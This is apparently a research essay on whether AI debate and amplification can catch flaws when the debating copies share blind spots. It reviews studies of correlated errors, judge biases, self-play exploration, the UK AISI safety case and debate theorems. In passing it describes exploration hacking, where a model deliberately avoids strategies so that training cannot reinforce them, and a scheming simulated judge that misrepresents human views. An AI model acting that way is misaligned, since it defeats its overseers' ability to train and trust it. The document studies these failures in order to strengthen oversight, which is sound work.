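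If the tester has reliable rates for pairs, and the silence formula is correct, simple algebra gives m and b. In the example, m = (0.37 − 0.181) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.3, and b = 0.1 follows. Masegosa and colleagues also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, such as "flawed" or "sound", the rate at which two voters are both wrong equals their average error rate minus half the rate at which they disagree. A developer can measure disagreement on answers that nobody has checked, and needs trusted labels only for the error rate. At a given error rate, more disagreement therefore means fewer joint errors, and *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) shows that it also lowers the upper bound on how often the majority is wrong.

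Tests like these have produced mixed results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, all written by AI agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. By contrast, *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had models from several vendors look for planted defects in a small specification. Detection was perfect in 18 of 20 cells of the results table. The two gaps were from different vendors and did not overlap, so at least one model found each defect.

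A small test can't show that b is negligible, though. If each of 300 flaws is caught by at least one copy, the tester can be 95% confident only that b is below about 1%. The test's design can also create joint misses, for example if a glaring error distracts every reviewer from a subtle one nearby. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which plants four errors at a time in copies of real scientific papers, looked for this effect and found none it could measure. A direct check, with each error in its own copy of a paper, was too expensive.

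Choosing the flaws is harder, because testers can plant only those they have thought of. The naming test has the same limit. Flaws that came to light later are a better sample. The home-care agency could give the copies its old schedules and see whether any copy anticipates the complaints families later made. The student's note proposes estimating correlation from a record of past debates, but adds that a patient adversary could behave well until it had a clean record.

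### Are AI outputs more correlated than human ones?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, all of the UK AI Security Institute) argues that AI research will contain more correlated errors than human research. The paper considers a developer who uses AI agents to study whether the next model is safe. Human researchers already share biases and assumptions, and agents with the same weights and training data share more. If the agents also trained against the same reward model, a system that scores outputs during training, they will have learned its biases too. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can, which makes the connections between papers harder to trace.

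One example is a set of ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model has no hidden agenda. Together they make the model look safe if their findings are independent, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong, even if every experiment was sound.

Debate and amplification give the person in charge no good way to allow for errors that the copies share. A debate about a deductive argument can come down to one disputed step, and if that step fails, so does the argument. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities. In amplification, a person might receive three replies, each giving a 90% chance that some danger is absent. The person can't tell from the replies whether they would all be wrong in the same circumstances, yet the final estimate depends heavily on this. Bowkis and colleagues add that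 findings can fail together even when no two of them are correlated, so checking every pair may not be enough. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but then the person has to trust the agent's choice. They suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These are diagrams of how one uncertain claim bears on another, and they can make shared assumptions explicit.

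The paper gives reasons to expect higher correlation in AI research but does not measure it. The best direct comparison comes from scientific peer review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were models from three different companies, so copies of one model would probably overlap more. However, these figures describe the criticisms reviewers raise, while b concerns what they all leave out. Two reviewers who both report an obvious error add to the overlap without sharing a blind spot. Journal editors also often choose human reviewers for their different expertise, which would lower the human figure.

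### The best reply

The strongest reply is that debate depends on b, the share of flaws that no copy would ever raise, and correlation does not show how large b is. A majority vote fails when most of the copies are wrong, but a debate can succeed if just one copy notices the flaw and the judge understands the objection. Copies may therefore be highly correlated even when b is very small.

A variant of the running example shows this. It has the same 37% miss rate and correlation of 0.19, but no blind spot. Instead, flaws vary smoothly in difficulty, from ones that nearly every copy catches to ones that few do (a beta distribution). Ten copies all miss a real flaw about 1% of the time, compared with 10% with the blind spot. If none of the ten objects, the chance of a flaw is 0.3% rather than 2.4%, and it keeps falling as more copies are added. Tests of single copies or pairs can't distinguish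 the two cases. Only tests of larger groups can, and few researchers have reported results in that form.

Even with b = 0.1, a single debate in which no copy objects cuts the chance of a flaw from 20% to 4.3%. The judge can lower it further by consulting someone with different blind spots. If a human reviewer catches half of the flaws that every copy misses, the chance of a flaw after ten silent copies and a silent reviewer is about 1.2%. People and models seem to notice different things, since Kim and colleagues found that 26% of the issues AI reviewers identified were ones no human reviewer had raised. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors AI judges share, and accounting for those errors before relying on the judges' agreement.

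This reply is convincing for a fixed model that a developer has tested on the right flaws. It is less convincing for a model still in training, because training changes b. Suppose a developer trains the model until its answers contain no flaw that a copy would raise. In the running example, this removes 18 of the 20 flawed answers in every hundred. The two that remain are both in the blind spot, so b is now 1. The copies will approve every answer, good or bad, and the judge can no longer learn anything from their silence. A value of b measured before training would give the judge false confidence, so the developer has to measure it again on the trained model's answers.

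## Whether the reward for winning makes a debater raise flaws it does not care about

A debater doesn't have to care about a flaw to raise it, because it is trained to win and it wins by pointing out flaws the judge cares about. A barrister who thinks a procedural rule is pointless will still cite it if that gets the other side's evidence thrown out. Similarly, Bob might not care whether people with dementia meet a new carer every day, yet attack Alice's schedule for causing this because he expects the judge to be appalled. If debaters do behave this way, a value error shared by both copies does little harm in debate, because the judge's values decide who wins and the copies only need to know what those values are.

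The argument has no counterpart in amplification, where no subagent earns anything by objecting. In debate, it needs four premises:

1. The judge would count the flaw against the answer once somebody stated it.
2. A debater can foresee this.
3. Training leads a debater to try the objection.
4. The objection wins more often than the other arguments the debater could make.

All four conditions have to hold for the same flaw. If each held for 80% of the flaws that the copies don't care about, independently of the others, the reward would lead a debater to raise only 41% of those flaws.

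### Whether the judge would care

For a patient human judge, the first premise follows almost directly from the definition of a flaw. But a judge in a debate may have only a few minutes, and also hears an opponent argue that the point doesn't matter.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far the style of an argument can sway such a judge. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had suspected them. Each model described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. The models could interpret the evidence differently but not invent any.

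The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to what one hears first;
- a preference for longer answers;
- trust in technical-sounding language;
- a failure to notice logical fallacies.

They did this equally often for the side that was right and the side that was wrong. Together with the four original debates, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people then judged one debate and received a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

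The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants could identify the rewritten side. Of those who could, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of the others.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of an average trick, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swung at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also told the models which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would lead models to use them.

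Speaking order seemed to matter too. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second, so about six in ten sided with whoever spoke first. However, each story used the same order in all its versions, and there were only four stories, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves.

An effect of this size wouldn't defeat a strong objection. Suppose Bob's point about continuity would win 75% of debates against a plain reply. If Alice's tricks worked as well as those in the experiment, it would still win about 68%. But an objection that would otherwise win 55% of debates would win only about 46%, and training would teach Bob to drop it. So human bias weakens the first premise mainly for flaws that judges find debatable or hard to weigh.

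Better judging procedures might help. In the experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. This should help a judge weigh a debater's objections more fairly, but it won't supply an objection that both debaters left out.

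The first premise is much less likely to hold when the judge is another copy of the debaters' model. Such a judge shares the value error and gives the strangers no weight. If Bob predicts this, he has good reason to talk about traffic instead. If he mentions continuity anyway, he wastes part of his limited space, tends to lose, and becomes less likely to mention it again. The better the debaters are at predicting this judge, the more reliably they will leave out flaws it doesn't care about.

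### Knowing what people value without valuing it

A model can learn what a judge cares about without caring about it too. For example, a model that has read what families write about home care can predict that a daughter will be upset when a stranger arrives to wash her mother. It can use this prediction to win a debate, just as it might use a prediction about traffic.

There is some evidence that models do this. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then kept only the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. Before a debate, they described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with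 it, and asked which side the model preferred to defend. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they believed.

A debater like this could be useful to a judge who cares about continuity, because it would take up that concern without sharing it. But Carro and colleagues made the task easier by telling the model what the judge was like and giving it both positions to choose from, whereas Bob has to come up with the objection himself.

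To foresee the judge's reaction, Bob therefore has to come up with the strangers as a possible objection and then predict how the judge will respond to it. A copy with a pure value error can do both, since it notices the strangers and merely thinks they don't matter. But a copy that never thinks of the strangers can't predict how the judge will respond to an objection about them, however well it understands people. So the reward for winning may compensate for a failure to count something as a flaw, but not for a failure to notice it. Kilov and colleagues found in their experiments that models were weaker at picking out morally relevant features than at reasoning about them, which suggests that the failure to notice may be more common.

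The two failures may also be hard to separate in practice, because a model that gives continuity no weight may seldom consider it when planning a schedule. If Bob asks himself what is wrong with the schedule, his own values will shape his answer. He is much more likely to think of continuity if he asks what this judge would hate about the schedule, because he will then draw on what he knows about people. A debater trying to win ought to ask about the judge, but it has to learn to do so.

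### Whether training ever tries the objection

Debate training is usually a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces arguments, and training makes the winning ones more likely. Training can't reinforce an argument that no debater produces. Even if the judge would always side with a debater who raised an objection about continuity, that reward has no effect on the model until a debater raises one.

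Self-play makes the difficulty worse because Alice and Bob have the same weights, so apart from differences in their roles, they draw their arguments from the same probability distribution. If Bob almost never produces the continuity objection, neither does Alice, and neither can learn it by losing to the other. Bob might learn that the objection works by losing to a different opponent that uses it.

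Suppose that the objection has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one debate. The chance that it appears at least once in N debates is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

For 100,000 debates, this comes to about 10%. An even chance of seeing the objection at least once would require about 693,000 debates, and a 95% chance would require about 3 million.

A single appearance doesn't teach the model much, either. Suppose the objection starts with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a debate, wins whenever it appears, and becomes 10% more likely to appear after each win. The expected wait is 1,000,000 debates for the first win, 909,000 for the second, 826,000 for the third, and so on, for a total of about 11 million debates before the objection becomes common. If the initial chance were one in a thousand, the total would be about 11,000. Meanwhile, every win for an argument about overtime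 makes such arguments more likely, which may make the rare objection even rarer.

No one knows whether one in a million is realistic, and the true figure surely differs a great deal between flaws. It is probably far too low for something as widely discussed as continuity of care. But it isn't absurd for a more obscure consideration, partly because Bob may have to do two unusual things in the same debate. Attacking Alice's schedule for sending strangers gains him little if his own does the same. He first has to propose a schedule with familiar carers and longer drives, which looks worse by every measure he cares about, and then give the reason for it. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. It would be much higher if a single thought about the judge led him to both.

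The success of self-play in board games is less reassuring for debate than it looks. A Go board has 361 points, so a program can give every legal move some chance of being tried, including moves that look bad. A program can't list everything a debater might say in the same way. Choosing the model's words more randomly mostly produces odd phrasing or nonsense, and seldom a new moral consideration.

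The overall win rate does not reveal a shared blind spot, because two evenly matched copies each win half the time however good or bad they are as critics. If neither copy ever mentions continuity during training, the developer will still see stable results and transcripts full of sensible arguments about traffic.

The best defence of this premise is that training reinforces habits as well as particular arguments. Bob may learn from debates about hospital menus and school timetables that asking how the people affected would feel helps him win. If he carries this habit over to home care, he may raise continuity in the first debate on the subject, without needing millions of trials to find that argument by luck.

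This is a reasonable hope, since capable models often do generalise this way, but it isn't something to rely on. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a model that Google DeepMind trained around 2022. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks AI companies count on this too much. A habit that Bob learns from school timetables could fail in the same way when the subject is intimate care.

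Developers can make the objection more likely to appear by telling each debater to list the people an answer affects and guess what each would complain about, or by giving the debater more time to think. If such an instruction raised the chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, 100,000 debates would contain about 100 examples instead of probably none. The instruction takes little effort to write and is well worth trying, but it will direct debaters to the kinds of consideration its writer had in mind.

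### Whether the objection wins

Even if Bob does raise continuity, that argument has to win more often than whatever else he could have said in the same space. If complaints about overtime win 70% of debates and those about strangers win 60%, training will favour complaints about overtime, even though a judge with time to reflect would care more about the strangers.

Bob may also argue poorly for a concern that he doesn't share. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, every pair of the four models debated the 145 questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

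The same result counts against the present argument. If both copies think that strangers are acceptable, Bob doesn't believe his own claim that they are a serious problem, while Alice believes her reply that they are not. If sincerity helps a debater, it helps Alice, who is defending the flaw. A handicap for insincere debaters therefore protects the judge only when the debaters' beliefs are sound.

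The evidence for such a handicap is not very strong. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for and against its own belief, it rated the insincere ones higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. So the models could apparently write a good case for a view they rejected. Sincere debaters may instead have won more often because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already agreed with them. For example, all four debaters consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise, and the judge may have had similar priorities. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's prior beliefs can affect how open it is to persuasion.

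The experiment also did not test whether catering to the judge helps a debater win. The models read a description of a vindictive judge, but the actual judge was instructed to be objective, so a model that chose a side to please the first then argued before the second. A better test of this premise would give the judge a concern that the debaters lack and measure how often they win by appealing to it.

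Bob can also win with unsound arguments. He can use padding and jargon in every debate, so he will discover them in training long before he discovers a rare objection. In the early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which shows how quickly this can happen.

Another rival is an argument whose error nobody can locate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes found this at OpenAI, in experiments where people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. After Barnes had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, some debaters began to win with long, complicated arguments that sounded right but were false. Neither side knew where the mistake was, so the honest debater could say only that there probably was one, and the other would reply that a real mistake could be pointed out. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.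 Irving wrote separately that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

An obfuscated argument differs from a shared blind spot, although both leave a flaw unexposed. In the physics debates, the honest debater suspected that something was wrong but couldn't find it. Bob could describe the problem with the strangers in one sentence, but either it doesn't occur to him or he sees nothing wrong with it. The two can still combine if Bob raises continuity and Alice answers with a complicated argument that frequent changes of carer are good for clients. Bob, who never cared about the subject, may be badly prepared to find the error. He would also have little time to recover, since Irving says that current models' accuracy decays and their debates fall apart after a few turns.

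### What the UK AI Security Institute's safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) also published as a post in 2025, lays out what such an argument would need if debate were the main method of training. It concerns an AI agent that does research for the company that built it, inside a datacentre with no outside connection. The argument makes four claims:

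- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, so that neither could do much better with a different strategy.
- When debaters play this well, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Training continues while the system is in use, so this fraction doesn't grow.
- The setting is one in which a few mistakes can do only a little damage.

The sketch explains why good play should lead to true answers by describing an imaginary procedure that works through the whole tree of arguments and asks a simulated human judge about each branch. This would take an enormous amount of computation, and debate is supposed to reach the same results with far less. The procedure has no debater blind spots, because the whole tree includes the argument about strangers, but real debaters follow only one path and choose it from the arguments they can think of.

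UK AISI lists three main assumptions, and each corresponds to part of the argument from winning.

**Good human input** corresponds to the premise that the judge would care. It requires that human judges make no large systematic errors and that a model simulating them reproduces their judgement accurately. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. UK AISI expects this requirement to be among the hardest parts of the case. Its main worry about the simulated judge is scheming, in which the judge deliberately misrepresents what people think. A judge that shares the debaters' value error would also misrepresent people, even without scheming.

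One commenter on the post doubted that even real people would provide good input, because a debate may raise a kind of question they have never considered. They may then give a confused answer or need a very long time to think. The institute's side replied that people might be right about most ordinary questions, and that the rules could make the system report uncertainty on others. The institute's proposal to let debaters overrule some human answers is one attempt to do this.

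**Exploration guarantees** correspond to the premise that debaters try the objection during training. They would be evidence that the debaters have not passed up strategies that would earn much more reward. UK AISI is mainly concerned with exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. A shared blind spot has the same effect on training but is unintentional.

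The institute has several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, but says it doesn't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees. Two of the ideas could miss an honest omission. The first is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, she was probably not holding anything back. But Bob starts from the same weights, so he is no more likely than before to think of continuity, and Alice will pass the test. The second is to draw many answers from a trusted model and pick the best, to estimate how much reward is still available. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the objection, a thousand answers will contain it about one time in a thousand. A third idea, which looks more promising for blind spots, is to analyse the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.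 That might reveal a gap before anyone could name what was missing, but the method is still to be developed.

The sketch mentions the innocent version of the problem, in which training might settle into a local optimum, a state that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. UK AISI says it has no good evidence against this. Two copies that never mention the strangers could be in such a state. Another commenter argued that these ordinary difficulties might be fatal, since there are far too many possible lines of debate to explore. The same commenter expected that further training would always bring some improvement, so developers wouldn't know when the debaters had become good enough.

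**A solution to obfuscated arguments** would cover part of the premise that the objection wins. UK AISI hopes to get one from prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. This is meant to stop Alice from winning merely because Bob can't locate a mistake. Solving obfuscated arguments wouldn't settle whether Bob argues well for values he doesn't hold.

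The sketch's list of assumptions only indirectly covers a debater's ability to foresee what the judge cares about. It requires that efficient debaters capable of near-optimal play exist and that training can find them.

The sketch also covers only research questions in AI and excludes those that involve value judgements, partly because UK AISI expects people to have fewer systematic biases about research. This restriction is sensible, but it puts the home-care schedule outside the safety case. Research questions still involve some choices about what matters. Whether a paper's framing is misleading, or an experiment left out an important risk, depends on what the reader would want to know. UK AISI notes that debates about whether a finished paper contains false claims might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading, and suggests that debating the agent's individual research decisions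 would help somewhat.

The sketch proposes a stricter check for the final paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This works against mistakes that the checker catches only some of the time, but not against a shared blind spot.

UK AISI doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, also sees a difficulty with the broader plan of having models supervise themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that training would probably go fine if a perfectly good superintelligent model could go back and supervise its own earlier versions. In reality, the earlier versions have to guide the later ones. In self-play, the debaters' initial blind spots therefore help determine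 which arguments later versions learn from.

Researchers disagree about how far better methods could overcome such problems. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records an August 2026 debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI alignment. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman systems is probably beyond current human institutions, or any much like them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving doesn't claim that existing methods are enough. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that no one can currently prove that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent model, even in a toy setting.

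## What the theorems about debate assume about the debaters

In most theorems about debate, identical debaters are harmless, and one theorem relies on the debaters being similar. According to a 2026 theorem, however, debate between identical models has no value. This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to, because the theorems rest on different assumptions about what the debaters can say and how well the judge can assess it.

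### Perfect play covers every objection

Irving and colleagues supported their 2018 proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with H, a computer program that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

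What H can settle depends on how much help it gets:

- **No statements.** H answers q alone, so it can settle only problems that a fast program can solve.
- **One statement.** A model supplies x, such as a proposed solution, and H checks it. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some x makes H output 1. This covers problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find.
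- **A statement and a reply.** Alice supplies x and Bob replies with y. The answer is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that Alice has some x for which H outputs 1 whatever Bob replies.
- **Many turns.** Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow like a power of the question's length, debate covers the whole class known as PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an exponentially long time.

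The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge H for which perfect play leads to the right answer. The proof uses the known result that any instance of such a problem can be turned into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning statement at each of her turns, and if it is false, Bob has one at each of his.

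For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a number with 100 digits. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half, and so on. After about 332 splits they reach a single number, and H only has to check whether it is prime. H does some addition and subtraction along the way but never counts the primes.

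This theorem holds even if the debaters are identical, because "for every y" covers every reply the rules allow, whether or not a particular model would think of it. A perfect Bob finds the winning reply even if he has the same weights as Alice. In the prime-counting debate, even an imperfect Bob can't overlook a kind of objection, because each of his moves is a choice between the lower and upper half. He may choose the wrong half, but he will try both during training.

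The home-care schedule is different. Let x be a schedule, y an objection, and H a judge who outputs 1 if the schedule still seems acceptable after the objection. The nearest-carer schedule fails the full formula, because the judge would reject it on hearing that clients with dementia will meet a stranger every day. But a real model only ever produces some of the possible statements. Call this set S. When two copies debate, the formula becomes

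∃x ∈ S, ∀y ∈ S: H(q, x, y) = 1

If every objection in S concerns cost or punctuality, the nearest-carer schedule can satisfy this restricted formula. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the judge assessed every statement correctly.

Gaps in S can help a bad answer survive by leaving out statements that would attack it, but they can also make a good answer lose by leaving out statements that would defend it. In the vacation debate, Bali loses if Bob has never heard of the expedited passport service, even though it was a good answer. A shared blind spot about an answer's flaws is more dangerous than one about its defences, because the judge receives a confident answer and no sign of a dispute.

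Irving and colleagues say that their complexity results are only analogies and that they don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, but it doesn't cover the case where the debaters are weak too.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) again assumes all-powerful debaters, and shows that the judge needs to read very little. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down every step of a long calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Such a judge has almost no chance of noticing a flaw that Bob doesn't point to, so the saving in the judge's time depends on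 Bob finding every flaw.

### Doubly-efficient debate needs someone to write the checklist

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent whose computation is unlimited.

The theorems start from a set of instructions, M, some of whose steps call for human judgement. In one example, M describes how to review whether caffeine helps students learn, by searching for studies, discarding any with clear methodological flaws, keeping only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combining the results. One debater, Alice, carries out the instructions and shows her work. Where a step needs human judgement, she predicts that judgement, for example by saying that three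 quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The other debater, Bob, can stop her at any step. People then judge only that step, and Alice wins if her prediction was close enough.

If people's answers are predictable and the instructions take T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of questions people have to answer doesn't depend on T. This would save people a lot of work on a legal contract or a home-care schedule with 8,400 visits a week.

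The theorems assume away both kinds of blind spot. M lists what to check, so the debaters don't have to think of it themselves. They can also consult an oracle, a black box that returns what people would say, so they don't have to share people's values. In practice, the oracle stands for the model's own ability to predict people.

However, two copies may mispredict people in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems may credit the debaters with too much accuracy, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. One of their definitions gives a partial answer. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the chance of a yes at each human judgement by at most δ changes the chance of a final yes by less than K × δ. Suppose K = 2 and both copies misjudge people in the same way, by at most 3 percentage points at every step. Bob sees nothing to dispute,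 and the chance of a final yes shifts by less than 6 points. But if nine people in ten would object to the strangers and both copies expect one in ten to object, the error is 80 points, and the resulting bound of 160 points is useless.

Enforcing the bound also takes many human answers. When people's answers vary, the judge has to poll them about the disputed step, and the published protocol requires about 20 million answers at K = 1.

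A more basic limit is that the theorems guarantee only the answer that M itself would give. Suppose the agency's instructions are to list the visits, find the nearest qualified carer for each, and check travel times and rest breaks. If Alice follows them perfectly, Bob can't win by mentioning the strangers, even if he thinks of them, because she has made no mistake for him to point out. If the instructions include a step about continuity, the copies don't have to think of it themselves, only to predict what people would say. The protocol is therefore a good way to apply a complete checklist to a task too large for people to check.

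In another version of the protocol, Alice writes and justifies the plan herself, and M only requires each step to be clearly correct. The plan then comes from the model, so the model's blind spots affect it again, and it can leave something out even if every step is correct.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that handle similar calculations with a single AI system and no opponent. If M already lists everything that matters, the main task left is to make sure the system carries M out correctly, and a second debater may not be the only way to do that.

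After training, no person takes part in doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the protocol on each new question and trusting Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If neither copy finds a problem with the nearest-carer schedule, the agency will receive it as a trusted answer.

### Prover-estimator debate asks Bob for probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out her whole argument. The debaters could save time by focusing on the disputed part, but this allows obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the error.

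For example, a computer can quickly tell that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Alice and Bob both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. If Bob has to choose one to dispute, he will probably choose a true one and lose.

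Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim under discussion into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The debaters then repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
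5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice gains at Bob's expense if his estimates are inconsistent with one another, or with the judge's decision, in the direction she named. In the example with 100 ranges, Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't find the false one either, so whichever she chooses, his estimate is probably off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

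Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain reward if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low without doing vastly more computation than she does. So if Alice chooses a strategy knowing that Bob will choose his best response to it, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

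This is an advance on obfuscated arguments, but it offers little protection against a shared blind spot. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, since debate is supposed to discover those answers. So the theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. In practice, they advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which is awkward if the same weights play both roles.

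Bob also has no turn in which to raise a new consideration. Suppose Alice breaks "this schedule is acceptable" into claims that the carers arrive on time, that they are qualified and that nobody misses a dose of medicine. All three are true, Bob gives each a 98% chance, and the judge confirms whichever one Alice picks. If Bob expected people to hate the schedule and gave the main claim only a 20% chance, he would lose points because that estimate doesn't fit his high estimates for its parts. Bob can't gain points from knowing about continuity unless the rule for combining subclaims makes it a condition of acceptability.

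Estimating probabilities does have one advantage, which is that Bob can lower his estimate without identifying a flaw. If he learned from people's verdicts on whole schedules that they reject 40% of those written for clients with dementia, he could allow for this without knowing the reason. But in this game the human judge decides only about the last subclaim, which Alice chose, so neither debater ever learns that people would have rejected the whole schedule.

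This protocol is also the one that relies on the debaters being similar. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented it to other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and a reader asked what happens if one debater, Alice, knows where a flaw is and the other, Bob, doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes that both debaters have the same methods of reasoning, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. If Alice were a very different or stronger model, she might find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. He said any result of this kind needs Bob to know what Alice knows. Building the debaters from different models to avoid a shared blind spot may therefore weaken the protection against deliberate deception.

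### Stable arguments and evidence that fails together

An argument is stable if small errors in Bob's estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. The original definition has two parameters, ε and ρ. If each of Bob's probabilities changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρ × ε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so if each of Bob's estimates is off by less than 2 percentage points, the conclusion must be off by less than 1 point.

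Many good arguments fail this test. Suppose the agency needs to show that none of its 400 clients will miss their medicine, and Alice offers one true claim for each client. If Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true and treats the claims as independent, he will put the chance that all 400 are true at 1.8%. Beth Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

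An unstable argument prevents an honest Alice from winning but doesn't help a dishonest one, so the protocol becomes less useful but remains safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by gathering several pieces of evidence for every human judgement in the argument and taking a majority vote. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of nine is wrong about 0.09% of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong less than once in 700,000 votes.

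This step requires each piece of evidence to be very likely right, whatever the other pieces show. Even if the other eight pieces turned out to be wrong, the ninth would still have to be reliable.

A shared cause of error breaks this condition. Suppose all nine pieces of evidence about the home-care schedule come from the agency's records of lateness and missed visits. On 10% of schedules, the real problem is something the records don't measure, and all nine pieces wrongly indicate that the schedule is good. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, and adding more evidence from the same records doesn't lower that rate.

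A shared blind spot sets the same lower limit on the probability that many copies all stay silent about a flaw. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* raises this limit as an objection to the majority vote. It adds that if one model, or several similar ones, supplies all the evidence, a single blind spot may cause several subclaims to fail at once.

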